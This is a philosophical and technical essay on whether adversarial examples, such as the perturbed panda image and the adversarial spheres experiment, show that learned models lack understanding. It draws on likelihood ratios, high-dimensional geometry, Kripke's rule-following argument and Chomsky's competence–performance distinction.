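# Whether adversarial examples show that a learned model lacks understanding

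## What the argument claims

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph of a panda, which an image-recognition network labelled "panda" with about 60 per cent confidence. They changed the pixel values by amounts too small for anyone to see. The network then labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99 per cent confidence.

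A picture like this is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has constructed or selected so that a given system gets it wrong, although the right answer is clear by an independent standard. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name. The change to the photograph is a *perturbation*, which is usually kept below a fixed size. An *error-finder* is a person or program that searches for inputs on which a system fails. For the panda, it was a program that used the network itself to calculate which way to change each pixel. *Natural inputs* are those that a system receives in ordinary use and that nobody chose for their effect on it. *Robustness* is the extent to which a system still gives right answers when its inputs change or an error-finder chooses them.

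Some writers define "adversarial example" more narrowly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the term only for a natural input $x$ plus a perturbation so small that $x$ and the altered input $\tilde{x}$ look identical. The wider definition also includes a reworded question or a strange position in a board game, which need not be close to any natural input.

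The "independent standard" is easy to supply for the panda, because the camera was pointed at a panda and, as Szegedy and colleagues remark, a change too small to see does not normally alter what a picture shows. The standard is harder to supply in other cases. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) points out that most adversarial images are artificial, and that there is usually no fact about what they "really" depict beyond what people see in them. This worry is serious for images that a program computes from scratch, but much weaker for a photograph with a known origin.

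### The inference

Many people conclude from such cases that the network never understood its task. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. The system fails on input $x$.
2. Anyone who understood the task would not fail on $x$.
3. So the system does not understand the task.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so a critic has to reject one of them. Premise 2 is the natural target.

The best-known statement of the inference comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. They write that classifiers with excellent test scores do not seem to learn the true concepts behind the labels, and that the algorithms have built "a Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake at points where such data rarely occur. (Potemkin was the Russian minister who, according to legend, put up painted house-fronts along Catherine the Great's route.) Later in the paper they make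 a milder claim, that labelling the test data correctly does not imply that a model truly understands the task.

These two claims need different support. The weaker one only removes a reason to believe that the network understands. It is hard to reject, because the panda example shows that a high test score does not guarantee correct answers even on inputs very close to those in the test set. The Potemkin remark makes the stronger claim, which gives a reason to believe that the network does not understand. Someone can accept the weaker claim and remain undecided about the stronger one.

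Both versions of the argument have since been applied to language. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* reports the milder claim from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning. He commented on headlines about machines passing a reading-comprehension test, saying the test showed that machines can highlight relevant passages, not that they understand them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) adopt the stronger claim and the Potemkin image. They say they have demonstrated that language models can answer key questions about a concept correctly "without true concept comprehension".

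The word "fails" in premise 1 also covers more than one kind of event. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits and gave them to two types of network. One mislabelled 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its mistakes. The other, a shallow network that responds strongly only near patterns it has stored, mislabelled 55.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 1.2 per cent in its mistakes. Such low confidence at least indicates that the input is unfamiliar. The panda example is striking partly because the network's confidence went up. But low confidence is not understanding, and the shallow network generalises poorly.

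### The counter-argument

The reply begins with how the failing input came to light. Its steps are:

1. An error-finder who puts in enough effort will find an input on which any deployed system fails.
2. So a search is about as likely to turn up a failure in a competent system as in an incompetent one.
3. Evidence that is about equally likely on two hypotheses gives little help in choosing between them.
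4. So finding a failure says little about the system's competence.

Competence here means the underlying ability to do a task, as distinct from performance on one occasion. The third step is a point about the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

$$\frac{P(\text{failure found} \mid \text{incompetent})}{P(\text{failure found} \mid \text{competent})}$$

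An error found by a determined search can be much weaker evidence of incompetence than an error on a random input. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the search succeeds against every incompetent system and 98 per cent of competent ones. The ratio is then about 1.02, and an observer who began at even odds should raise the probability that the system is incompetent from 50 per cent to roughly 50.5. If $x$ is instead a natural input drawn at random, on which a competent system fails one time in a thousand and an incompetent one fails one time in five, the ratio is 200, and a single failure should raise that probability from 50 per cent to about 99.5.

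Plenty of evidence supports the first step for learned models. Szegedy and colleagues report that, for every network they studied and every sample, they could always produce a nearly indistinguishable image that the network got wrong. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow reports the same for every model he and his colleagues had tested, including "nearest neighbor", a simple method that gives a new item the label of the most similar stored one.

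A sceptic can grant all of this and answer that none of these models understands anything. Failures in a hundred learned models don't show how often a search succeeds against a *competent* system, which is the denominator of the ratio. Estimating this requires systems whose competence nobody disputes, such as people and well-tested ordinary software. Goodfellow thought at the time that people don't make the same mistakes as the models. Adversarial examples built for one model often fool others, he reasoned, so they would be optical illusions for us if our brains made those mistakes too. Google DeepMind (2024) has since reported that adversarial images do affect human perception, "albeit subtly". The comparison is not yet fair, because nobody can read the connections in a person's brain and calculate the most damaging change to an image, as an error-finder can with a network.

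The phrase "enough effort" also covers very different amounts of effort. A flaw that a program finds in a second and one that takes a team of experts a year to find both satisfy the first step, but they are not equally probable in a competent system. The counter-argument concerns only the existence of a failure. Other facts about the failure, such as what it is like, how small a change produced it, and whether the same change works on thousands of inputs, may be far more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

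### Why care about inputs that nobody meets?

Zack Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, raises the practical form of the objection by asking why it matters that a classifier fails on images mathematically constructed to fool it, if it works on the images one would naturally encounter. He first gives what he calls the mundane reply, that many real applications have to handle inputs from untrusted people. The reply he cares about is that adversarial examples show what the classifier has learned. Engineers may believe they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned to recognise "a squiggly alien set" of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

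This argument partly avoids the likelihood-ratio point because it treats the failure as a measurement of where the network's boundary runs, not as an exam mark. It also claims less about the network than a quick reading suggests, since Davis's complaint is that the engineers do not understand what they have built. He concludes, tentatively and "to my inexpert eyes", that better training may smooth the boundary out.

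His dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players* presents the objection more fully. One speaker asks why it matters that an image generator works nothing like a human artist inside, if it can do a commissioned artist's job. The other answers that the squiggles become dangerous once a powerful system searches over them. This worry applies mainly to learned models of human values. Davis still has this worry in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, but he grants that learned values can be robust enough for production use.

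### Three senses of "understanding"

Premise 2 is that anyone who understood the task would get $x$ right. Whether that is plausible depends on what "understanding" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

If understanding means reliable success, premise 2 is false, because a reliable system can make some errors and $x$ may be one of them. A program that sorts 9,990 of every 10,000 bird photographs correctly understands the task in this sense. A defender of the inference could also require success on inputs chosen to cause errors. That requirement is fair for a spam filter, because some of its inputs come from people trying to fool it, but odd for a program that sorts a photo album.

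Premise 2 is much easier to defend if understanding means succeeding for the right reasons. Suppose a pupil gets full marks in arithmetic by copying from an answer key. If the teacher changes one number in a question, the pupil still writes down the old answer. A pupil who had worked out the sum would have noticed the new number, and the wrong answer is exactly the one that copying would produce. The answer key is an extreme case of a *shortcut*, a cue that gives right answers in training and testing without being what makes them right.

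The inference works in this sense only if the shortcut and the right reason give different answers on $x$, and someone knows why the system failed. Why models fail on altered images is still disputed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism", before adding evidence for a hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues had argued for in 2022. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a more general caution, using the example of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses perfectly by looking up stored replies. Good behaviour alone cannot distinguish such a machine from a thinker, so one needs evidence about how a model processes information internally. An adversarial example is also behaviour, and a wrong answer on its own reveals no more about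 the process behind it than a right one does.

Understanding can mean *having the same concept that people have*. Buckner gives the example of birds with an extra type of colour receptor, which see stark contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Such a bird might sort feathers reliably, and by real differences, without sharing our colour categories. Premise 2 is easiest to defend in this sense, because two parties who share a concept should agree on clear cases if nothing interferes, and the altered panda is a clear case.

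The argument then supports only a weaker conclusion, that the network lacks *our* concept of a panda. It may still have some other workable one. Premise 1 also becomes harder to state. According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), it is not quite right to say that a perturbation makes a system misclassify a stop sign, unless the system was a stop-sign detector to begin with. Otherwise the system is still tracking some property S, as it always did, and the perturbation has produced a stop sign that lacks S. Davis's squiggly set is a property of this kind.

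Buckner leaves open whether S is any good. It might be a real pattern that people cannot perceive, or it might be an artefact of the network's processing, as lens flare is an artefact of the camera. Lens flare is useful for working out where the light came from, but it is not part of the scene. The human concept is the standard for pandas because the task was to apply human labels. But nobody has a comparable reason to prefer patterns that people find intelligible when predicting how proteins fold, which is one of Buckner's cases.

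The Potemkin remark draws on all three senses. According to the remark, the network succeeds reliably on natural data but has not learned the true concepts, and the word "fake" implies that its success came about in the wrong way. The panda example is fairly direct evidence that the network has not learned the true concepts, but showing that its success is fake also requires an account of the mechanism.

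### Nearly all natural inputs, and every possible input

Much of the disagreement comes down to two standards that sound alike. Write $f(x)$ for the system's answer, $y(x)$ for the right one, and $D$ for the distribution of natural inputs, meaning how often each kind turns up in ordinary use. A system is right on nearly all natural inputs if

$$P_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y(x)\,] \leq \delta$$

for some small $\delta$, say one in a thousand. It is right on every possible input if $f(x) = y(x)$ for all $x$ whatsoever. The first statement is about an average, and a test set of ordinary photographs gives a good estimate of it. The second has no exceptions, and no test set could establish it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take $256^{150{,}528}$ forms, a number more than 362,000 digits long. The photographs that people will ever take are a vanishing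 fraction of these.

A network can therefore have a tiny $\delta$ and still behave badly almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35 per cent of them. The test is slightly unfair, since the network could answer "none of these" only by giving every digit a low probability. Even so, nobody could have predicted this behaviour from the network's good results on real digits.

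Robustness to small perturbations lies between the two standards. It requires that, for nearly all natural $x$, the answer stays right under *every* perturbation below a certain size. Here too, average and worst-case performance can differ. In one comparison by Szegedy and colleagues, the network still classified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable. Perturbations found by search, with about a sixteenth of the spread, reduced accuracy to zero. They took this to mean that the failures lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues disagree and find broad regions of failure, reached by moving in the right direction. On either account, someone who tested only random changes would greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

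A defender of premise 2 needs a standard for understanding that is stricter than being right on nearly all natural inputs but looser than being right on every possible input. The first standard would let no constructed input count against understanding, while the second would rule out understanding after a single failure, even in a person who once misread a word. The defender also needs a reason why a system that understood would have got this particular $x$ right. With the panda the reason is easy to give, since nothing about the picture that bears on its being a panda has changed. When an error-finder has had to search for a long time and far from ordinary cases to reach $x$, the defender still has to supply a reason.

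## Why a search finds errors in a nearly perfect classifier of two spheres

Nobody can write down the distribution $D$ of natural photographs or the exact boundary between pandas and everything else. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues designed a problem with a simple formula for both in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres". Because the right answer is always known, the problem is good for checking whether a search finds failures in a system that is almost always right, and how much such failures should count.

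### The experiment

Each input is a list of 500 numbers, which represents a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to determine which sphere a point is on. Adding up the squares of the 500 numbers is enough to do this correctly, because the total is 1 on the smaller sphere and 1.69 on the larger one.

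Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 20 million new ones, and it classified them all correctly. An error rate above about 1.5 in ten million would probably have produced at least one mistake in this test, but a lower rate could have gone undetected.

The search for errors started from a random point on one of the spheres and moved it in small steps, using the network's gradients (the directions in which its error score rises fastest). After each step, the program put the point back on the sphere it came from, so the right answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the search reached an error at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

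In a random two-dimensional slice through the space, the network's boundary ran neatly between the two circles, so random inspection would have missed the problem. In slices along the directions the search found, the boundary was badly warped, and in one of them the network misclassified the outer sphere's entire circle. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although some may have existed.

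### Why the errors are so close

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions add up to 1. Each squared coordinate therefore averages $1/n$, and a coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.045 for $n = 500$. When $n$ is large, the values of a single coordinate follow a bell curve with this standard deviation. The point's height above the equator follows the same curve, whichever direction one picks as north, so almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around any given equator.

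Suppose a classifier gets 0.1 per cent of the sphere wrong, and its errors form a cap around the north pole. On a bell curve, 0.1 per cent of values lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins at a height of $3.09/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.14$. A typical point is close to the equator, so it is only about 0.14 from the edge of the cap. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 0.1 per cent of the surface reaches less than 4 degrees from the pole, but in 500 dimensions it reaches to within about 8 degrees of the equator.

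A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors farthest away. This follows from an *isoperimetric inequality*, a relative of the fact that a circle encloses the most area for its perimeter. If the errors form some other shape, or many scattered patches, they come at least as close to the average point. So for any classifier with error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere, however it works, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error satisfies, approximately,

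$$d \;\lesssim\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction $\mu$ of a normal distribution lies. At a constant error rate, the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dimension grows. Improving accuracy increases the distance only slowly. An error region that covers a millionth of the sphere, a thousand times less than before, is still at most about $4.75/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.21$ from a typical point.

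Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three different designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as the geometry allows. The first network fits the limit slightly less well. If its errors formed a cap at a distance of 0.18, they would cover about 3 in 100,000 of the inner sphere, and ten million test points would have included nearly 300 errors, but they included none. The network's errors must therefore be rarer and less compactly arranged than such a cap, so the geometry explains most of their closeness but not all of it.

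### How much a successful search should count

When errors are merely rare, an error-finder doesn't even need gradients. If a classifier fails on a fraction $\mu$ of random inputs, then $N$ random tries turn up at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-\mu)^N \approx 1-e^{-\mu N}$$

With an error rate of one in a million, the chance of finding at least one error in three million random tries is $1-e^{-3}$, or about 95 per cent. A computer can make three million tries quickly, but random search becomes impractical when errors are much rarer. Gilmer and colleagues estimate an error rate of $10^{-20}$ for one of their networks. At a billion tries a second, a 95 per cent chance of hitting one of its errors would take about 9,500 years. They could still measure how far its errors lay from random points, because a gradient search moves towards errors instead of trying points at random.

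The same formula shows how the likelihood ratio changes as the error-finder tries more inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system that understands a task fails on 1 per cent of natural variations of a question, that one that doesn't understand it fails on 20 per cent, and that the failures are independent. The probability that ten variations expose at least one error is then about 0.1 for the first system and 0.9 for the second. An observer who began at even odds and learns that the ten variations exposed an error should now be about 90 per cent sure that the system does not understand the task.

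If the error-finder tries 460 variations, the system that understands fails on at least one with probability 0.99, and the other system does so with probability practically 1. Finding an error then raises the probability that a system lacks understanding from 50 per cent to only 50.25 per cent.

The error-finder can recover much of the lost information by also reporting how many variations it tried before the first failure. In this example, a failure on the first variation is 20 times as probable in the system that does not understand as in the one that does. A first failure on the 15th is about equally probable in both. A later first failure is evidence for competence, and one on the 30th should lower the observer's probability that the system lacks understanding from 50 per cent to about 4.

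The speed at which a search finds an error indicates how common errors are only if the search tries points at random. The steps of a gradient search are not independent, and it may find an error quickly just because the gradient led it to one. For the spheres, the 20 million correct answers are far better evidence of the error rate than the search is.

### Do photographs behave like spheres?

The bound assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere, but photographs are not distributed this way. Several theorists have tried to drop this assumption. Their work relies on *concentration of measure*, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that is not too small.

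Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved theorems for data on a sphere and for data in a cube, which is a more natural home for images because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. On the sphere, consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the surface. A random member of it is either misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with another label, with probability at least

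$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

where $V$ compares the density of the class at its densest point with that of an even spread over the whole sphere. Everything depends on $V$. In 500 dimensions with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the guarantee is above 99.99 per cent if $V$ is 2. If $V$ is 100,000, the formula gives a number below zero, and every probability is at least zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

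The theorem also covers perfect classifiers, because Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example. Where two classes share a border, a point just across it correctly has a different label. Such a point is not an adversarial example in the sense used here, because the system has not made a mistake.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, avoids this difficulty by assuming that the classifier makes some errors. His result applies to any class whose distribution meets a technical condition, including bell curves and evenly covered spheres. An error-finder can then fool the classifier on most inputs once the perturbation is somewhat larger than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$, where $\sigma$ measures the natural spread of the class and $\mu$ is the classifier's error rate on it. This threshold is infinite for a perfect classifier.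 The two-spheres bound is a special case, apart from slightly looser constants. Dohmatob tested the prediction on real data only with handwritten digits, where accuracy did fall slowly and then suddenly as the perturbations grew. However, the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the digits might not meet his condition, and the pattern could have other causes.

Measurements on real images suggest that geometry explains only part of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues built an artificial error region that contained 1 per cent of handwritten digits and was 6.59 away from the rest on average. A network they trained on the digits had a lower error rate, 0.7 per cent, yet its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Its errors could have been about five times as far away, so concentration of measure cannot explain why they were so close.

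In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this comparison into a general method and applied it to several image datasets. In most settings they found a large gap between the robustness that geometry permits and the robustness the best models achieve. They used a heuristic algorithm to estimate the limit, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) questioned whether those estimates were close enough to the true value. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more accurate estimates strengthened the original conclusion. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the gap shows only that a more robust pattern of errors could exist, and that finding a classifier with that pattern may be much harder or even infeasible.

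Shafahi and colleagues have perhaps the clearest evidence that high dimension alone does not explain why classifiers are easy to fool. They enlarged the handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that the enlarged digits are no harder to classify robustly if the permitted perturbation grows with the image. Yet an ordinary network became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weaknesses in training. When they used *adversarial training*, which adds inputs built to fool the model together with the correct answers, the results scaled with image size as the theorem predicts.

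### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoid the unknown distribution of photographs by starting from a single picture and adding random noise to every pixel value. They draw the noise from a bell curve, so its geometry is known exactly.

If the network's boundary near an image is flat, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Suppose a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each. The noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the original. If the network gets 1 per cent of them wrong, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the original. So even a 1 per cent error rate on visibly noisy copies implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original than those copies are.

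Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images came close to this prediction, for both small pictures and large photographs. In one case, the network labelled 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. That is about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodles, so individual pictures can depart considerably from the rule.

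This result carries over to real images better than the inevitability theorems do. It makes the panda less mysterious, but it does not rule out that the network lacks understanding. People cope with noisy pictures considerably better than these networks did, and finding noisy pictures that the networks got wrong took no search. In terms of the likelihood ratio, errors under random noise resemble the ten natural variations more than the 460. The link also has exceptions. Ford and colleagues describe a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training made more resistant to small perturbations but no better under noise.

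### Theory since 2023

The inevitability theorems seem to conflict with people's ability to recognise slightly altered pictures easily. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) resolve this conflict in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* by considering how much space the data occupy. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if almost all the inputs of at least one class fall within a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. If every class is concentrated in such a region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, though their proof does not show how to find it.

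In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked whether photographs are packed in this way. They used pictures of seeds and food, as well as computer-generated images, at several resolutions. The share of the space that each class occupied shrank at least exponentially with dimension. When they put their volume estimates into Shafahi's bound for the cube, the guaranteed probability was negative. The estimates are rough because the researchers produced the 30,000 or more pictures in each class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering as few as 300 originals. But the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the guaranteed probability to be positive.

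Across 192 trained networks, attacks generally became easier as image resolution rose. For one seed classifier, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images was about ten times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the way geometry combines with the data or the design of the networks. Another possible cause is non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer but that a small perturbation can reverse. Gorton and Lewis favour superposition, the overlapping storage of many features in few units.

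Researchers still use isoperimetric arguments. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies them to networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so we can't draw conclusions about competent networks from their failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep-learning theory, presents the sphere bound but concludes that it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, which seems right on present evidence.

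### Nobody needs a million points to notice two radii

Even on the spheres, where the geometry holds exactly, it explains only why errors are close once there are some, not why the network makes any. A person who measured the distance of a few points from the centre would find two values, 1 and 1.3, and would have a rule that classifies every point correctly. The network had not learned this rule after training on 50 million points.

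The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the two radii are obvious only in a drawing. A person given a printed list of 500 numbers would need some knowledge of geometry to think of squaring the numbers and adding the squares. In two dimensions, where anyone would see the circles at once, the same kind of network learned from 100 points, and the search found no errors. But this does not fully answer the objection, as a second experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows.

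The network is very well suited to the task. It rotates the point, squares each of the 500 new coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned weight $\alpha_i$, and compares the total with 1. It classifies every point correctly if every weight lies between $1/1.69 \approx 0.59$ and 1. If even one weight is above 1, a point of the inner sphere that lies entirely along that coordinate gets a total above 1, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

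After training on 50 million points, the network had all 500 weights in the right range and no adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the spheres as a case in which even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to one million points, the network still made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of its 500 weights were wrong according to the paper's text, or 394 according to the caption of its histogram.

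The network could be so accurate because a typical point has squared coordinates of roughly similar size. Their weighted sum then depends mainly on the average weight, so weights that are too high offset others that are too low. The network misclassifies a point only when too much of the sum comes from coordinates whose weights are wrong in the same direction, and such points are extremely rare. Ordinary training does little to correct these weights. When the researchers started the network with perfect weights and continued training it, its average score improved further, but within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again. By their estimate, a network of this type can ignore 62 per cent of a point's 2,000 coordinates and still make only one error in $10^{14}$.

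Gilmer and colleagues describe such a network as fundamentally "misunderstanding" the task. That description is too harsh if understanding means reliable success, since a system with one error in $10^{14}$ is more reliable than almost anything people use. But it is right if understanding means succeeding for the right reasons, because the correct rule treats all directions alike, while this network gets its answers from weights that are mostly wrong but whose errors happen to average out.

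The sphere experiment therefore supports the counter-argument only in part. It confirms that a search can find errors in a system that is reliable by any ordinary standard, so finding an error is poor evidence of unreliability. But if a program applied the correct rule exactly, the search would succeed with probability 0, not 0.99, so one confirmed error proves that the network does not compute that rule. A probability of 0.99 makes sense only for systems that can understand a task and still get it wrong. People are the obvious candidates, because someone who knows the rule still has to square and add 500 numbers and will sometimes get the total wrong.

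## What a person's mistakes in addition show about ability

Suppose a bookkeeper adds correctly, except that she always forgets to carry from the hundred-thousands column into the millions. When she adds 4,718,264 and 2,530,913, she gets 6,249,177, which is a million too low. The mistake never appears in her ordinary accounts because the sums there are smaller. Someone looking for her errors would find it almost at once, because about half of all pairs of random seven-digit numbers require that carry.

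Most people would say that she means addition by "plus" and sometimes gets it wrong. But another description fits her answers better. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 when the hundred-thousands column carries and 0 when it does not, and define

$$x \boxplus y = x + y - 1{,}000{,}000 \cdot c(x,y)$$

Every answer she gives, including the ones we call mistakes, is a correct value of this function. Why say that she adds imperfectly rather than that she computes $\boxplus$ perfectly?

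### Why a list of answers cannot settle it

The philosopher Saul Kripke made this kind of question famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which presents an argument that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the main example. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57, and says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

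$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, she should have said 5. Her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. He does not doubt her memory or her arithmetic.

Kripke had three objections to the obvious reply that she was always *disposed* to say 125, as a glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody strikes it. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so they also fit a function that gives the sum for manageable numbers and 5 for all others. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, which is Kripke's own example. If the bookkeeper means whatever function matches her dispositions, then she means $\boxplus$, and her answers are never wrong. Third, her dispositions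 determine only what she will say, not what she *ought* to say if she means addition. Kripke thought that almost all the objections came down to this third one.

Saying that she would give the right sum in ideal conditions doesn't resolve the dispute. If those conditions include a brain with enough extra matter to handle any number, nobody knows what such a person would say. If they are defined as the conditions in which she carries out her intention to add, anyone who says this is assuming what is in dispute.

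Not all philosophers accept this. Paul Coates, in *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation*, defends the appeal to dispositions, partly by arguing that for many ordinary words, nobody could coherently be disposed to make systematic mistakes. That seems more plausible for "green" than for "plus", since adding is a procedure that a person can get wrong in the same way every time.

Kripke's argument implies that even a complete record of a system's right and wrong answers would not determine which rule to judge it by. But the argument applies to everyone, so it cannot show that a network in particular lacks understanding.

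Kripke also considered calculating machines. If a gear slips and a calculator gives a wrong answer, it has malfunctioned only relative to the program its designer intended. The machine's physical workings alone don't make the answer an error. A learned classifier is a harder case because its designers choose the task and the training labels but don't write the rule. Misclassifying the altered panda is clearly an error by the standard of the labels, but that doesn't settle whether the network also broke a rule it had learned.

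In practice, people do judge what others mean. According to what Kripke calls the sceptical solution, we may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, and there is no deeper fact to find. The teacher in his example allows a child more mistakes in large sums than in small ones, as long as a wrong answer still looks like an attempt at the proper procedure. The bookkeeper does well by this standard, because only one of the seven digits in her answer is wrong and the missing carry explains it. An answer of 5 would be bizarre, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other people are no longer justified in saying that a speaker means plus if she gives bizarre answers.

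The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, so agreement with the community cannot fix the meaning of "plus" either. This is a serious objection to the sceptical solution as a theory of meaning, but a weaker one to the teacher's rule of thumb, which is only about evidence.

### Knowing the rules and using them

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard account of such cases in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the actual use of language, which also depends on memory, attention and circumstances. Consider this sentence:

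> The cheese that the rat that the cat chased ate smelled.

Most readers lose track of the sentence "The rat that the cat that the dog bit chased ran away." It uses the same construction as "the rat that the cat chased," which is good English, but uses it twice, with one clause nested inside the other. According to Chomsky, the rules of English permit the longer sentence, but readers run out of working memory before they can match the nouns to the verbs.

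One objection is that the distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure. One could say that a parrot is fully competent in English but has severe limits on performance. Some linguists have complained that "performance" became a label for dismissing inconvenient data.

An excuse of this kind is testable only if it names a limit that can be identified independently of the failure, and if removing that limit restores success. Working memory meets both conditions. Psychologists can measure it with tasks that don't involve nested sentences, and a reader with a pencil, who has less to remember, can work out that the cat chased, the rat ate and the cheese smelled. By contrast, nobody has found a limit in parrots whose removal lets them hold a conversation.

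If the bookkeeper gets the right answer once she writes a small 1 above the millions column, a lapse of memory or attention explains her mistake. The function $\boxplus$, which matched all her unaided answers, then doesn't match the ones she gives on paper. If she still drops the carry with paper and all the time she wants, she probably never learned that part of the procedure.

Her corrected answer is evidence of ability only if the help did not supply the correction. Telling her to add a million to her answer would also correct it, but would show nothing about what she knows.

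Kripke's objection to ideal conditions doesn't apply to this test, because it requires only a pencil and paper, not an enlarged brain that nobody can try out. His sceptic could still reinterpret what the bookkeeper writes, so the test doesn't refute him. But his doubt applies equally to everybody, so it gives no reason to treat the bookkeeper differently from someone who never makes mistakes.

The network's mistake on the altered panda picture is harder to excuse as a shortage of some resource. Removing the noise brings back the right label, but it also changes the question, like giving a bookkeeper a sum without the difficult carry. A defender of the network would have to name a resource that the network runs short of when it processes the altered picture, and then supply more of it. Language models have better candidates for such a resource, such as the space they have for written working.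 A fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for the limits of both.

### Interference from outside and from inside

Glass wrapped in thick packing does not break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the glass's disposition to break. C. B. Martin and John Heil hoped to answer Kripke with this idea. On their view, a person who makes a slip in addition still has the disposition to add correctly, but something has interfered with it.

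Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, accept that some slips are compatible with following the same rule all along, as when a loud noise distracts someone who is adding and she forgets to carry. But they also imagine a man who forgets to carry when he adds 187 and 23, even though he has silence, coffee, pencil and paper, and nothing outside him interferes.

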